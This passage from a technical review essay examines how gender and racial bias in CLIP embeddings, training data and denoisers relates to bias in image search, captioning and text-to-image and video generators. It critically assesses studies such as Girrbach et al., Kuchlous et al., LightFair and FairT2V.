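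The neutral captions had no consistent effect on how much the fine-tuned models exaggerated gender stereotypes. On one set of questions, the exaggeration decreased for a version of ALBEF but increased for BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias before fine-tuning and bias after it are independent. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of models, most of which they trained only once. The inconsistent effect could be noise.

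The neutral captions did make most of the models perform more equally for men, women and people of unspecified gender on another set of questions and in image search. The original training therefore still affected the fine-tuned models, though not their scores on the measure of stereotypes.

When the researchers used gender-neutral captions to search for images, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, regardless of how biased they had been before fine-tuning. Most of this imbalance was already in the image collection, which contained 345 pictures of men and 207 of women.

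Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, ran a more controlled experiment. They created a biased image model by training it to tell men from women, and less biased ones by training them to recognise things like hats. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other features. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in false positives, such as detecting earrings on someone who isn't wearing any.

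Starting from the biased model increased the gap for four of the 11 features: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The effect faded with more data. The choice of starting model stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Changing the mix of photographs in the fine-tuning data also reduced the gap. At first, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising this to 30% reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.27 without making the model less accurate. At 40%, the gap was 0.05, with a small loss of accuracy.

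These results are good evidence that fine-tuning can overwrite a bias, at least when it changes the whole model. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned every layer, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can do. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that biases can survive fine-tuning even when the new data do not contain them. Wang and Russakovsky think this is probably because that study froze some layers.

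By that reasoning, the systems that Ramos and colleagues built should have kept CLIP's biases, because CLIP was completely frozen. But their connectors were trained on hundreds of thousands of images, far more than the 4,096 that were enough to overwrite the most persistent bias in Wang and Russakovsky's tests. A connector can also learn to ignore part of a frozen CLIP's output. The amount of new training may therefore matter more than whether CLIP is frozen, but no experiment has varied the two separately with CLIP.

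### Direct use and further training

The search study and the language-model study contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Ghate and colleagues compared faces, words or photographs within one model at a time, whereas Ramos and colleagues compared whole models. A score can work for comparing items within a model but not for comparing models.

The studies also differ in what happens between the two measurements. In the search study, the association score and the search use the same embeddings, so a bias cannot disappear between them. This is true even for BLIP-2, which has a trained link between an image encoder and a language model, because both measurements came after that training. In the language-model study, CLIP's bias was measured first, and the connector, Phi-3 and a large amount of new data came afterwards.

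The most plausible reading is that an association score predicts bias in an application that uses the embeddings unchanged, but may not do so after further training. The studies of text are consistent with this. Further training often weakened the link between association scores and bias in applications, whereas Sivakumar and colleagues found that patterns of bias persisted when models were only prompted.

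The second half of that claim should stay at "may not", because there are signs that some of CLIP's bias does reach captions. The 2023 fairness evaluation of CLIP also tested a captioning system that combined a frozen CLIP with a partly retrained GPT-2. For one set of photographs of chefs, the captions used the word "chef" for 33% of the men and none of the women, although they mentioned a "chef's" hat or uniform for some of the women. Reducing the bias in CLIP's embeddings seemed to help, for example by changing "nurse" to "doctor" in one caption. But the researchers checked this on only a few handpicked images. They had also removed gendered words from the training captions, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the change to CLIP.

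The association score is a reasonable warning sign for a company that runs a photo search, but it saves little work because anyone who can calculate it can also run the searches and count who appears in the results. For a captioning system, the captions need testing even if CLIP has a low bias score.

Researchers could compare the two uses more fairly with the 29 CLIP models by measuring one stereotype, such as the association between women and nursing, in each model's embeddings, in its search results and in the captions of a system built on it. If the embeddings predicted the search results across models but not the captions, further training would probably be the reason. If they predicted neither, the high correlations within each model would be little help in choosing between models.

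## Training-data counts as a predictor of bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion

CLIP and image generators both learn from pictures and captions on the web, so they can share a stereotype even if neither got it from the other. The training data may therefore predict the bias of both. To test this, Girrbach and colleagues counted how often women and men appear in LAION-400M alongside thousands of words, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They compared these counts with an association score in CLIP and with the pictures that Stable Diffusion produces for the same words.

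### Counting women and men in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a list of web addresses, and some of the images they point to disappear every year. The copy the researchers used, downloaded in September 2022, had about 376 million image-caption pairs, or 90.7% of the original. The object-detection program YOLO11 drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in all. The researchers discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

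One person checked the boxes in 200 images. Everything was correct in 82.5% of the images, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. YOLO11 found men and women about equally well. It did slightly better with men on one test set and with women on another, so it probably didn't skew the counts.

To label gender, the team had three vision-language models sort 3 million of the boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled identically, and used it to label the whole dataset. The classifier was right for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but this was a lenient test because the three models had also agreed on most of those boxes. It matched human labels 95% of the time on one dataset and 90% on another, though the second seems to contain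 a fair number of wrong labels.

On the 648 images that two people had also labelled, the classifier never labelled a man as a woman or the reverse. It sometimes chose a gender where the people saw no clear one, for example by relying on the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden. This is a slight worry in a study of stereotypes, because if the classifier labels a half-hidden figure as a woman based on a nurse's uniform, it adds a stereotype to the counts meant to measure stereotypes. For ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.638).

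For each word, the researchers found all the captions that contained it and kept the images that showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that showed only women. They used 2,261 social roles and occupations from one published list and 356 words from another, which includes many adjectives. Every word appeared in at least 100 captions.

For the rarest words, the share could be imprecise. Only about 29% of the images in the dataset contained a person large enough to label. At that rate, the share for a word with 100 captions would be based on 29 images or fewer, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points for an even split. Images with captions about sailors and clients probably show people more often than that. Errors of this kind would tend to make the correlations with the models too low.

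### How well the counts predict the two models

The study used CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on LAION-400M. Each word's association score was its mean cosine similarity with images of women minus its mean cosine similarity with images of men, divided by the standard deviation of all these similarities. The search study used a similar score for single faces.

The researchers calculated the scores with three image sets: pictures from LAION-400M, photographs from another web dataset, and computer-generated faces. For the list of roles and occupations, the correlation between the counts and the scores was 0.84 with the LAION images and 0.75 and 0.80 with the other two sets. The pattern was similar for 12 CLIP models. The correlations were lower for the list with many adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people, as "rich" does in a caption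 about chocolate cake.

For Stable Diffusion, the outcome was the share of women in its pictures. The researchers gave versions 1.1 and 1.4 the prompt "A picture of a sailor", and the equivalent for each of 3,710 words. They kept a picture only if it showed exactly one person and a vision-language model could label that person male or female. For each version, they stopped at 100 such pictures or 500 attempts per word. At 100 pictures per word, the two versions would produce 742,000 pictures in total. The share of women had a correlation of 0.80 with the training-data counts for both versions.

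The counts therefore accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words for CLIP and about 64% for Stable Diffusion. Predictions from the counts are useful but fairly rough. If the share of women in the pictures had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across words, they would typically be off by about 18 points.

Girrbach and colleagues say that training-data counts predict 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. This percentage is a share of the variation in bias between words, not of the total amount of bias. It does not mean that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias.

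### What the correlation leaves out

Both models seem to lean more toward men than their training data does. Words that appear about equally often with women and men in the data tend to be closer to men in CLIP's embedding space. In Stable Diffusion, many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produce mostly pictures of men. Both findings fit the male default that Kazemi and colleagues found when they inverted CLIP.

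Stable Diffusion also seems to turn a word's moderate gender majority in the training data into a large one in the pictures. This would produce an S-shaped curve on a graph, but fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only 1 to 3 percentage points more of the variation. The researchers suspect that words with mostly women in the data but mostly men in the pictures worsen the fit.

The counts are also much better at distinguishing words such as "nurse" and "sailor" than at ranking similar words. In a separate analysis of 59 crime words, all except "felony" were closer to men in both the data and CLIP, but the correlation among these words was low. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. A more likely reason is that the words hardly differ in gender, so there is little to predict. A small sample makes a correlation less certain but doesn't usually lower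 it.

Another possible reason is that this analysis measured bias in the data differently, as the share of women's captions that contained a word minus the share of men's captions that did. A rare word always scores close to zero on this measure, even if every picture captioned with it shows a man.

The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The counts therefore provide no evidence about what predicts racial bias, including the link between Black men and crime that the benchmark studies examined.

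The results for Stable Diffusion also cover only pictures that show one person with a clear gender. If it took 400 attempts to get 100 usable pictures of a "client", the reported share would describe only a quarter of what a user would see. The other pictures might show groups, people of unclear gender or nobody.

### Can CLIP's scores predict the pictures?

The counts correlate at about 0.80 with CLIP's association scores and at 0.80 with the share of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures. It is tempting to conclude that the association scores must predict the pictures about equally well, but this doesn't follow. If one measure has correlations r₁ and r₂ with two others, the correlation between those two must lie between

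r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) and r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With both correlations at 0.80, this is 0.64 − 0.36 to 0.64 + 0.36, or 0.28 to 1.0. The counts account for 64% of the variation in each model, and the result depends on the other 36%. If CLIP and Stable Diffusion depart from the data in the same way for every word, their correlation is 1.0. If their departures are unrelated, it is 0.64, and if they are exactly opposite, it is 0.28. With the lowest of the three CLIP correlations, 0.75, the range starts at 0.20, and with the highest, 0.84, it starts at 0.35. (These ranges assume that all the correlations cover the same words.)

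The association scores could explain anywhere from 8% to 100% of the variation in the pictures. The lower end is unlikely, because it's hard to see why CLIP would lean towards women for exactly those words where Stable Diffusion leans towards men. A correlation of 0.64 or somewhat more seems a reasonable guess, and 0.64 would mean that the scores explain 41% of the variation.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the direct correlation between the two scores, although the researchers had both for thousands of words. It would be easy to calculate because they have published the generated images and the CLIP models are public. It would be the largest test so far of whether an association score in CLIP predicts what an image generator depicts. A high correlation would show that CLIP scores predict differences between words, but not that they predict differences between generators.

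### A common cause

Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a private collection of images and captions. It doesn't contain the LAION-trained CLIP models in this study, so those models can't have caused the bias in its pictures. If their association scores do predict that bias, the relationship must have another explanation.

The obvious explanation for why bias scores from CLIP's embeddings would predict bias in Stable Diffusion's pictures is a common cause in the training data. If most web pictures with the word "sailor" show men, CLIP will place "sailor" near men and Stable Diffusion will mostly produce male sailors. As with the occupation classifier that Steed and colleagues trained, the score could then predict the bias without causing it, and editing CLIP's embeddings wouldn't necessarily change the pictures. Experiments that alter the generator's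 own text encoder are needed to find out whether it does.

The direct correlation between the two models would roughly test this explanation. If the counts explained everything the models had in common, it should be about 0.64. A correlation of 0.80 would mean that the models also resemble each other in ways the counts don't explain. With the counts held constant, their correlation would still be (0.80 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.44. The remaining correlation could come from other features of the shared data, such as words that often appear with "sailor", or from errors in the counts.

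"Shared data" is also a loose description, because the two versions of Stable Diffusion learnt from subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection than LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues expected the two collections to be similar, and the LAION-400M counts did predict Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as they predicted the bias of models trained on LAION-400M itself. This suggests that the choice of dataset matters little for these differences between words. Counts from any large collection of English captions might work nearly as well, because they would all reflect who does which job and whom people photograph doing it.

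CLIP itself could have caused some of the skew in the data. LAION filtered its datasets with OpenAI's CLIP, and in the test by Kuchlous and colleagues, CLIP matched "nurse" less well to male medical staff than to female staff. A filter with this bias would discard more images of male nurses than of female nurses, and every model trained on the remaining data would learn from a more skewed set. The counts can't show how large this effect is, because they cover only the images that passed the filter.

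A stronger test of whether the data causes the bias would be to train CLIP twice, once on the original data and once on a version with equal numbers of women and men for some of the words. If the association scores moved towards zero for those words but not for others, the imbalance in the data must have contributed to the bias.

### Does Stable Diffusion exaggerate its training data?

The S-shaped curve suggests that Stable Diffusion exaggerates the imbalances in its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of this apparent exaggeration comes from comparing the pictures with the wrong captions. They studied 62 occupations, using four neutral prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and 500 pictures per occupation and prompt. For each occupation, they also took 500 training images with the occupation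 in the caption. They measured amplification as

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. In their example, 25% of the training images of engineers show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, so the amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

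The prompts don't state the person's gender, but more than half of the training captions do, and they mention it more often when the gender is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had a caption that mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Suppose there are 20 images of female mechanics and 80 of male mechanics. Leaving out those whose captions mention gender removes about 14 of the women and 24 of the men, and the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A generator that produces 10% women for the prompt "a mechanic" is therefore reproducing the share in the training images whose captions don't mention gender.

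Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and then used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | Four neutral prompts | 12.57 |
| Those that don't mention gender | Four neutral prompts | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four neutral prompts | 6.76 |
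| Those most similar to the prompts, without gender | Four neutral prompts | 4.35 |
| All that mention the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Those that don't mention gender | The same captions | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is partly a result of captions that state gender. When a caption says "female mechanic", Stable Diffusion almost always produces a woman, so the pictures match the data whatever the model has learnt about mechanics. The 2.05 is a fairer figure, and is small but statistically different from zero.

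The calculation also leaves out any occupation that had mostly women in the training images and mostly men in the generated images, or the reverse. Girrbach and colleagues found many words that shifted from mostly women to mostly men. The low averages are good evidence that mismatched captions inflate amplification, but they exclude these reversals, which are one of the clearest ways Stable Diffusion departs from its data.

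The mismatch explains the skew in the pictures, but people who type "an engineer" into Stable Diffusion still get images in which 10% of the engineers are women. Because of the mismatch, developers might be able to reduce the skew by rewriting the training captions to mention gender less selectively.

Girrbach and colleagues' counts include captions that mention gender, as in the first row of the table. Counts without these captions might predict the pictures better and straighten the S-shaped curve a little.

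### The guidance scale

Part of the exaggeration comes from how Stable Diffusion and similar generators use the prompt. At every step, the denoiser makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then moves the picture further in the direction of the difference. The guidance scale controls how far. A scale of 1 means no extra push, and the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

In an idealised case where only the person's gender affects how well a picture fits the prompt, the odds of getting a woman at scale w are

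odds without the prompt × (odds at scale 1 / odds without the prompt)^w

Suppose 60% of the people a generator depicts without a prompt are women, so the odds are 1.5. Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 3 then changes the share of women from 30% to 3% in one occupation, from 80% to 97% in another, and from a small majority of 55% to a minority of 45% in a third. The shares follow an S-shaped curve that favours men, much like the one for Stable Diffusion. Real generators are less extreme, because many things besides gender affect how well a picture fits a prompt.

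Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair!*, found this pattern in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. They compared low and high guidance scales for 25 occupations, each worded four ways. In FLUX.2, a higher scale increased the majority in 96.2% of cases where most real workers are men, but in only 39.6% of cases where most are women. The difference was much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% against 70.8%. Both generators seemed to favour women without a prompt. When the researchers shifted the prediction without a prompt towards men, the push towards men in the finished pictures weakened, which supports their explanation.

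Other settings also affect bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) made bias stronger or weaker without retraining the model by changing how a generator removes noise, for example by adding fresh noise along the way. The counts in LAION-400M and the association scores in CLIP don't change with these settings. They may predict which occupations will have more women in the generated images than others, but they can't predict the percentages unless the settings are known.

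## Whether a biased text encoder causes biased images

Bias in CLIP can predict bias in an image generator without causing it, because the two models learn from similar data. The generator's own text encoder is a more likely cause, since the denoiser gets all its information about the prompt from that encoder. But the denoiser also learns from its training images, so it might produce mostly male doctors even with a neutral encoder.

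### A theorem about similar prompts

Kuchlous and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a biased embedding is enough to skew the pictures a generator makes. They compare the distributions of pictures for "nurse", "woman nurse" and "man nurse" using total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same picture. If 99% of the pictures for one prompt show women and 60% of those for another do, the TV is at least 0.39.

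The theorem makes two assumptions. The denoiser has to respond smoothly to the prompt, meaning that moving the embedding by a distance d changes the denoiser's output by at most L × d, where L is a constant. And "woman nurse" and "man nurse" have to produce almost entirely different pictures, with a TV of at least 1 − ε for some small number ε. Let e be the embedding of a prompt and T the length of the denoising process. Then if

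‖e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)‖ ≤ ε / (L√T)

it follows that

TV(nurse, woman nurse) ≤ ε and TV(nurse, man nurse) ≥ 1 − 2ε

If ε is 0.05 and the generator always draws a woman for "woman nurse", at least 95% of its pictures for "nurse" will show women.

The proof has three steps:

1. Run the denoiser with each of the prompts "nurse" and "woman nurse", whose embeddings are a distance d apart. At every moment its outputs for the two differ by at most L × d. A standard result for diffusion models, based on Girsanov's theorem, adds up the squared differences over the whole process. It shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most T × L² × d².
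2. Pinsker's inequality states that the TV is at most the square root of half this divergence. If d is no more than ε / (L√T), the TV is therefore no more than ε.
3. The pictures for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" are at least 1 − ε apart, and those for "nurse" are within ε of those for "woman nurse". By the triangle inequality, the pictures for "nurse" are at least 1 − 2ε from those for "man nurse".

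The problem is the theorem's premise, which Kuchlous and colleagues themselves call "extremely strong". They measured 12 occupations in CLIP, and "firefighter" had a cosine similarity of 0.971 to "male firefighter". For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.971), or about 0.24. The theorem therefore limits the TV to 0.24 × L√T. A TV cannot exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative once L√T is more than about 4.2. To rule out an even split between men and women, ε must be below 0.25, which requires L√T to be below about 1.

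Real generators are almost certainly far more sensitive than that. Stable Diffusion's compressed picture consists of 16,384 numbers, so the noise that the denoiser estimates typically has a length of about 128. With an L of 1, changing "firefighter" to "male firefighter" could alter the estimate by at most 0.24, or 0.2% of its length, so the prompt would have almost no effect on the denoiser's output.

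The theorem also requires "nurse" to be extremely close to "woman nurse", while association tests measure only whether "nurse" is closer to women than to men. "Firefighter" had a similarity of 0.919 to "female firefighter", and an association test would measure a male lean of 0.052. The theorem doesn't establish how a gap of that size affects the pictures. Kuchlous and colleagues say that balanced pictures require an unbiased embedding, but they have proved only that balance is impossible when two embeddings are nearly identical.

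### A generator trained on equal numbers of men and women

Stable Diffusion was trained on skewed pictures, so its output alone can't show whether the embeddings contribute to its bias. Kuchlous and colleagues therefore trained a small generator from scratch on 36,000 pictures, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each of three groups (nurses, philosophers and people in general). Only the embeddings were biased. They came from the Google News word embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied, in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", "philosopher" is closer to "man" (a similarity of 0.290, against 0.176 for "woman"), and "person" is about equally close to both.

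The researchers made the training pictures with Stable Diffusion. Everyone in them was white with black hair. The nurses wore blue scrubs in a hospital and the philosophers wore tweed jackets in a library, so gender was the main difference within each group. The generator trained on these pictures learnt to associate each one with several words, such as "man", "nurse" and "person" for a male nurse. It produced pictures only 64 pixels wide, and many were poor. The researchers started with 170 of these for each prompt and discarded those without a recognisable person, gender or occupation. Two reviewers agreed on the gender in the rest.

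| Prompt | Usable pictures | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

The shares of women follow the bias in the embeddings. The difference between nurses and philosophers is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.02), although neither share is clearly different from 50% on its own. But all the pictures come from a single training run, and the researchers discarded more than a third of the nurses. If the male nurses were harder to recognise, discarding them would have raised the share of women. Swapping the vectors for "nurse" and "philosopher" and retraining the generator would be a good control. If the embeddings caused the skew, the philosophers should then be mostly women.

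There is also a theoretical reason to expect a small effect. Half the training pictures for "nurse" showed men, so a perfectly trained denoiser would draw men half the time, wherever the vector for "nurse" lay. The vector's position matters only because a real denoiser treats similar vectors in similar ways. More training might have brought the share of women closer to 50%. Even without it, the share was only 59.6%, whereas 3,000 portraits of nurses from six generators included no men. The experiment is reasonable evidence that biased embeddings can skew pictures, but not that they account for most of the skew in real generators.

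Kuchlous and colleagues also compared embeddings and pictures in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For 146 professions, they calculated how much closer CLIP's embedding of the profession was to the male version of the prompt than to the female version, and found that this correlated only mildly with the share of men in the pictures. The study of training-data counts did not make this direct comparison, though it covered far more words.

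### CLIP as a judge of pictures

A biased CLIP can also affect generators that don't use it as their text encoder, because developers often judge generators by CLIPScore, which is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a prompt and the picture made for it. Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google Images and scored every photograph against both "doctor" and "nurse". This was sensible, because it keeps a difference in picture quality from being mistaken for a stereotype.

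| Prompt | Average score for men | Average score for women |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 |

On these averages, a generator that draws only female nurses would score 0.833, and one that draws equal numbers of men and women would score 0.803. A developer who trusted the score would prefer the first. The paper reports that a generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses scores over 5% higher than a balanced one, but its figures give a difference of about 2.5%. The 5% is the advantage over a generator that draws only female doctors and only male nurses.

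The researchers propose a standard for a fair score, which they call multiaccuracy: each group's average score must be within α of its average true match between picture and prompt. If the true match with "nurse" is the same for pictures of male and female nurses, the scores of two generators can differ by at most 2α, whatever mix of men and women they draw. For "nurse", CLIPScore's gap of 0.061 means α is at least 0.03.

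Their best remedy was to compare each picture with both "male nurse" and "female nurse" and keep the higher score. The result stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. They tested it on only two occupations, and it works only for groups that someone has listed. It could also fail if CLIP matched women to "female nurse" better than men to "male nurse".

A biased score does more harm when developers use it to train or adjust a generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that raising CLIP's score turned more than a quarter of the women in their pictures into men. CLIP's bias could therefore enter a generator whose text encoder is unrelated to CLIP.

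### From the prompt to the picture

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) tried to find where in the generator gender bias begins. They wrote roughly 73,000 sets of three prompts, one neutral, one feminine and one masculine, that were otherwise identical. Most were made by changing "person" in a photograph's caption to "woman" or "man". The generator started from the same random noise for all three prompts in a set. They then measured whether the neutral version was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one in the text embedding, in the compressed picture after the last denoising step, and in the finished picture. For one collection of captions, the cosine similarities to the neutral version were as follows, with the feminine version first in each pair.

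| Stable Diffusion version | Text embedding | After denoising | Finished picture, measured with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.909 / 0.931 | 0.770 / 0.798 | 0.794 / 0.808 |
| 2.0 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.767 / 0.790 | 0.797 / 0.817 |
| 2.1 | 0.980 / 0.982 | 0.755 / 0.782 | 0.805 / 0.820 |

The neutral version was always closer to the masculine one, and the other collections of captions gave the same result. This male default also appears in the CLIP measurements by Kuchlous and colleagues, where "librarian" and "teacher" were slightly closer to their male versions, although most American librarians and teachers are women.

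Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists from there. Their numbers don't fit this conclusion very well. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use a different text encoder from version 1.4, and their gap in the text embedding is only 0.002, compared with 0.022 in version 1.4. Yet their gap after denoising is 0.023 or 0.027, nearly the same as version 1.4's 0.028. If the encoder were the main source of the bias, a much less biased encoder should have led to a smaller gap in the images.

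Cosines from two encoders aren't directly comparable, and the newer encoder puts the neutral, feminine and masculine prompts very close together. But the imbalance is also smaller in relative terms. If distance is measured as 1 minus the cosine, the feminine prompt was 32% farther from the neutral one than the masculine prompt was in version 1.4, and about 11% farther in version 2.0. The gaps in the pictures were similar, which suggests that the denoiser adds a male default of its own, or at least doesn't depend much on the size of the encoder's imbalance.

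The gender in a prompt also affected things that the prompt didn't mention. In version 2.0, children appeared more often in pictures for feminine prompts, and baseball teams in pictures for masculine prompts. Objects that the prompt mentioned mostly appeared at similar rates for both. The differences in what the generator added could come from either the encoder's associations or the denoiser's.

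### Changing the text encoder

Replacing or adjusting the encoder is a stronger test of whether it causes biased images than measuring its bias. *LightFair* (2025) first measures the encoder's bias and then adjusts the encoder. For each of 80 occupations, it measures how much closer CLIP's embedding of the occupation is to pictures of one gender than to pictures of the other. Occupations with larger gaps also had more gender-skewed generated images, based on 500 images per occupation.

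For six occupations, *LightFair* then compares the gap between text embeddings with the corresponding gap between embeddings of the generated images. The image gaps were larger, and the paper concludes that the encoder introduces bias and the denoiser amplifies it. This may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Cosines between texts have a different range from cosines between images, so a larger image gap doesn't necessarily mean a stronger bias.

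The main experiment retrained part of the text encoder and left the denoiser unchanged. The retraining aimed mainly to make each occupation's embedding equally distant from pictures of each group. The table shows the bias in the generated images before and after retraining, on a scale where 0 means each group appears equally often.

| Bias | Version 1.5, before | Version 1.5, after | Version 2.1, before | Version 2.1, after |
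|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Race | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

If the gender score is the difference between the shares of men and women, the typical split in version 1.5 went from about 87/13 to about 65/35. The images still matched their prompts, as measured by CLIP. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) also reduced gender and race bias without retraining, by adjusting the text embeddings during denoising.

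These experiments show that the text embedding can control who appears in the picture, but not that it caused the original skew. Changing the embedding could offset a bias that arises in the denoiser. Writing "male nurse" in the prompt also produces men without any change to the denoiser, and that doesn't show that the denoiser was unbiased. If *LightFair* made the embeddings equidistant, the bias of 0.30 that remained must come from the denoiser or from something that the distances don't capture.

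### The same test with video

In *FAIRT2V*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about Open-Sora, a video generator that uses CLIP as one of its text encoders. They calculated how strongly CLIP's embeddings of 16 occupations lean towards men or women. They also generated 100 videos for each of four of these occupations, using neutral prompts such as "A nurse is working". The videos leaned the same way as the embeddings, showing mostly men for "CEO" and "doctor" and mostly women for "nurse" and "teacher". Four occupations are too few to measure how close the relationship is, and almost any sensible bias score would predict the correct gender for these four.

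The researchers then moved each neutral embedding to a point between its male and female versions, slightly closer to the one it had leaned away from. People labelled the gender of the people shown in 60 videos per occupation. The paper reports a score that is 0 for an even split and about 0.216 when everyone has the same gender. Each score corresponds to a particular majority.

| Occupation | Score before | Majority before | Score after | Majority after |
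|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0.216 | 100% | 0.045 | 78% |
| Doctor | 0.153 | 96% | 0.017 | 68% |
| Nurse | 0.192 | 99% | 0.023 | 71% |
| Teacher | 0.009 | 63% | 0.007 | 62% |

The change for the first three is far too large to be due to chance. But the score doesn't show which gender is in the majority, so the 78% for "CEO" could be men, if the method corrected too little, or women, if it corrected too much. Either way, an embedding near the middle did not produce an even split. Zhong and colleagues call the text encoder the primary source of bias, but their experiment, like *LightFair*'s, shows only that editing the embedding can correct the bias.

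The two methods seem to rest on different assumptions about when gender is determined during generation. *LightFair* uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising process and the corrected one for the rest, because gender isn't visible yet in the first quarter. Zhong and colleagues use the corrected embedding for roughly the first half and then return to the original, because they think the early steps determine who the person is. Both methods use the corrected embedding in the second quarter, so their results are compatible if gender is mostly determined then. The timing may differ between image and video generators, though.

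### Bias in the denoiser

The clearest evidence that denoisers have a bias of their own comes from generators with no text encoder, where any skew must come from the denoiser and the pictures it learnt from. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one such generator and one that takes prompts. Its method, DiffLens, is used to find the parts of the denoiser that affect a person's apparent gender, race or age. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the denoiser's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then estimates how much each feature affects a classifier's probability that the picture shows, for example, a man. Turning the most influential features up or down changes the balance of apparent gender, race or age in the pictures.

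A result in *MoESD* (Wang and Specia, 2024) suggests the same about Stable Diffusion. When Wang and Specia used an earlier method to remove gender information from the text embeddings, some prompts produced only male faces. One explanation is that the denoiser generates men by default when the embedding doesn't specify gender. Wang and Specia instead suggest that the method pushes embeddings in a direction that is itself biased.

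They also found that the encoder's gender bias predicted the majority gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures for 79% of occupations. This figure may be inflated, because they chose a setting of their measure by how well it matched the same pictures. Always guessing "male" might also have done well if most occupations had a male majority in the pictures.

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, tried to calculate how much bias the stages after the text encoder add. They used CLIP to measure the gender association of words and of the pictures that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 made from them, then subtracted the first from the second. For Stable Diffusion, the difference was at most 0.02 for male-dominated jobs such as engineer, but 0.06 for nurses and 0.09 for beauticians. If the numbers are right, the later stages add most of the female stereotype. But the calculation subtracts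 cosines between texts from cosines between pictures, so it has the same problem as *LightFair*'s claim about amplification.

*FairFlow* (2026) also traces gender and race through the newer denoisers in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. It uses pairs of prompts that name the same occupation but a different gender or race, copies one layer's activity from the first prompt's run into the second's, and checks whether the second image becomes more like the first. In both models, a few layers had most of the effect, which makes them a sensible place to intervene. But because the prompts state the gender or race, the experiment shows how the denoiser uses that information, not where it comes from when the prompt leaves it out.

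### Does correcting one part suffice?

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) argue in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* that developers need to correct both the text encoder and the denoiser. Their method, CO-ALIGN, first adjusts the text encoder so that "nurse" is equally similar to "male nurse" and "female nurse". It then adjusts the denoiser so that the weights it relies on for "nurse" overlap equally with those for "male nurse" and "female nurse". They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 pictures for each of four occupations, and compared it with methods that change only one part.

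They measured fairness discrepancy, the square root of the summed squared differences between each group's share and an equal share. With two genders, dividing it by √2 gives how far the majority's share is from 50% on average.

| Part changed | Gender discrepancy | Average gender majority | Race discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.564 | 90% | 0.558 |
| Text encoder (fine-tuning) | 0.050 | 54% | 0.198 |
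| Denoiser (DiffLens) | 0.046 | 53% | 0.401 |
| Both (CO-ALIGN) | 0.032 | 52% | 0.043 |

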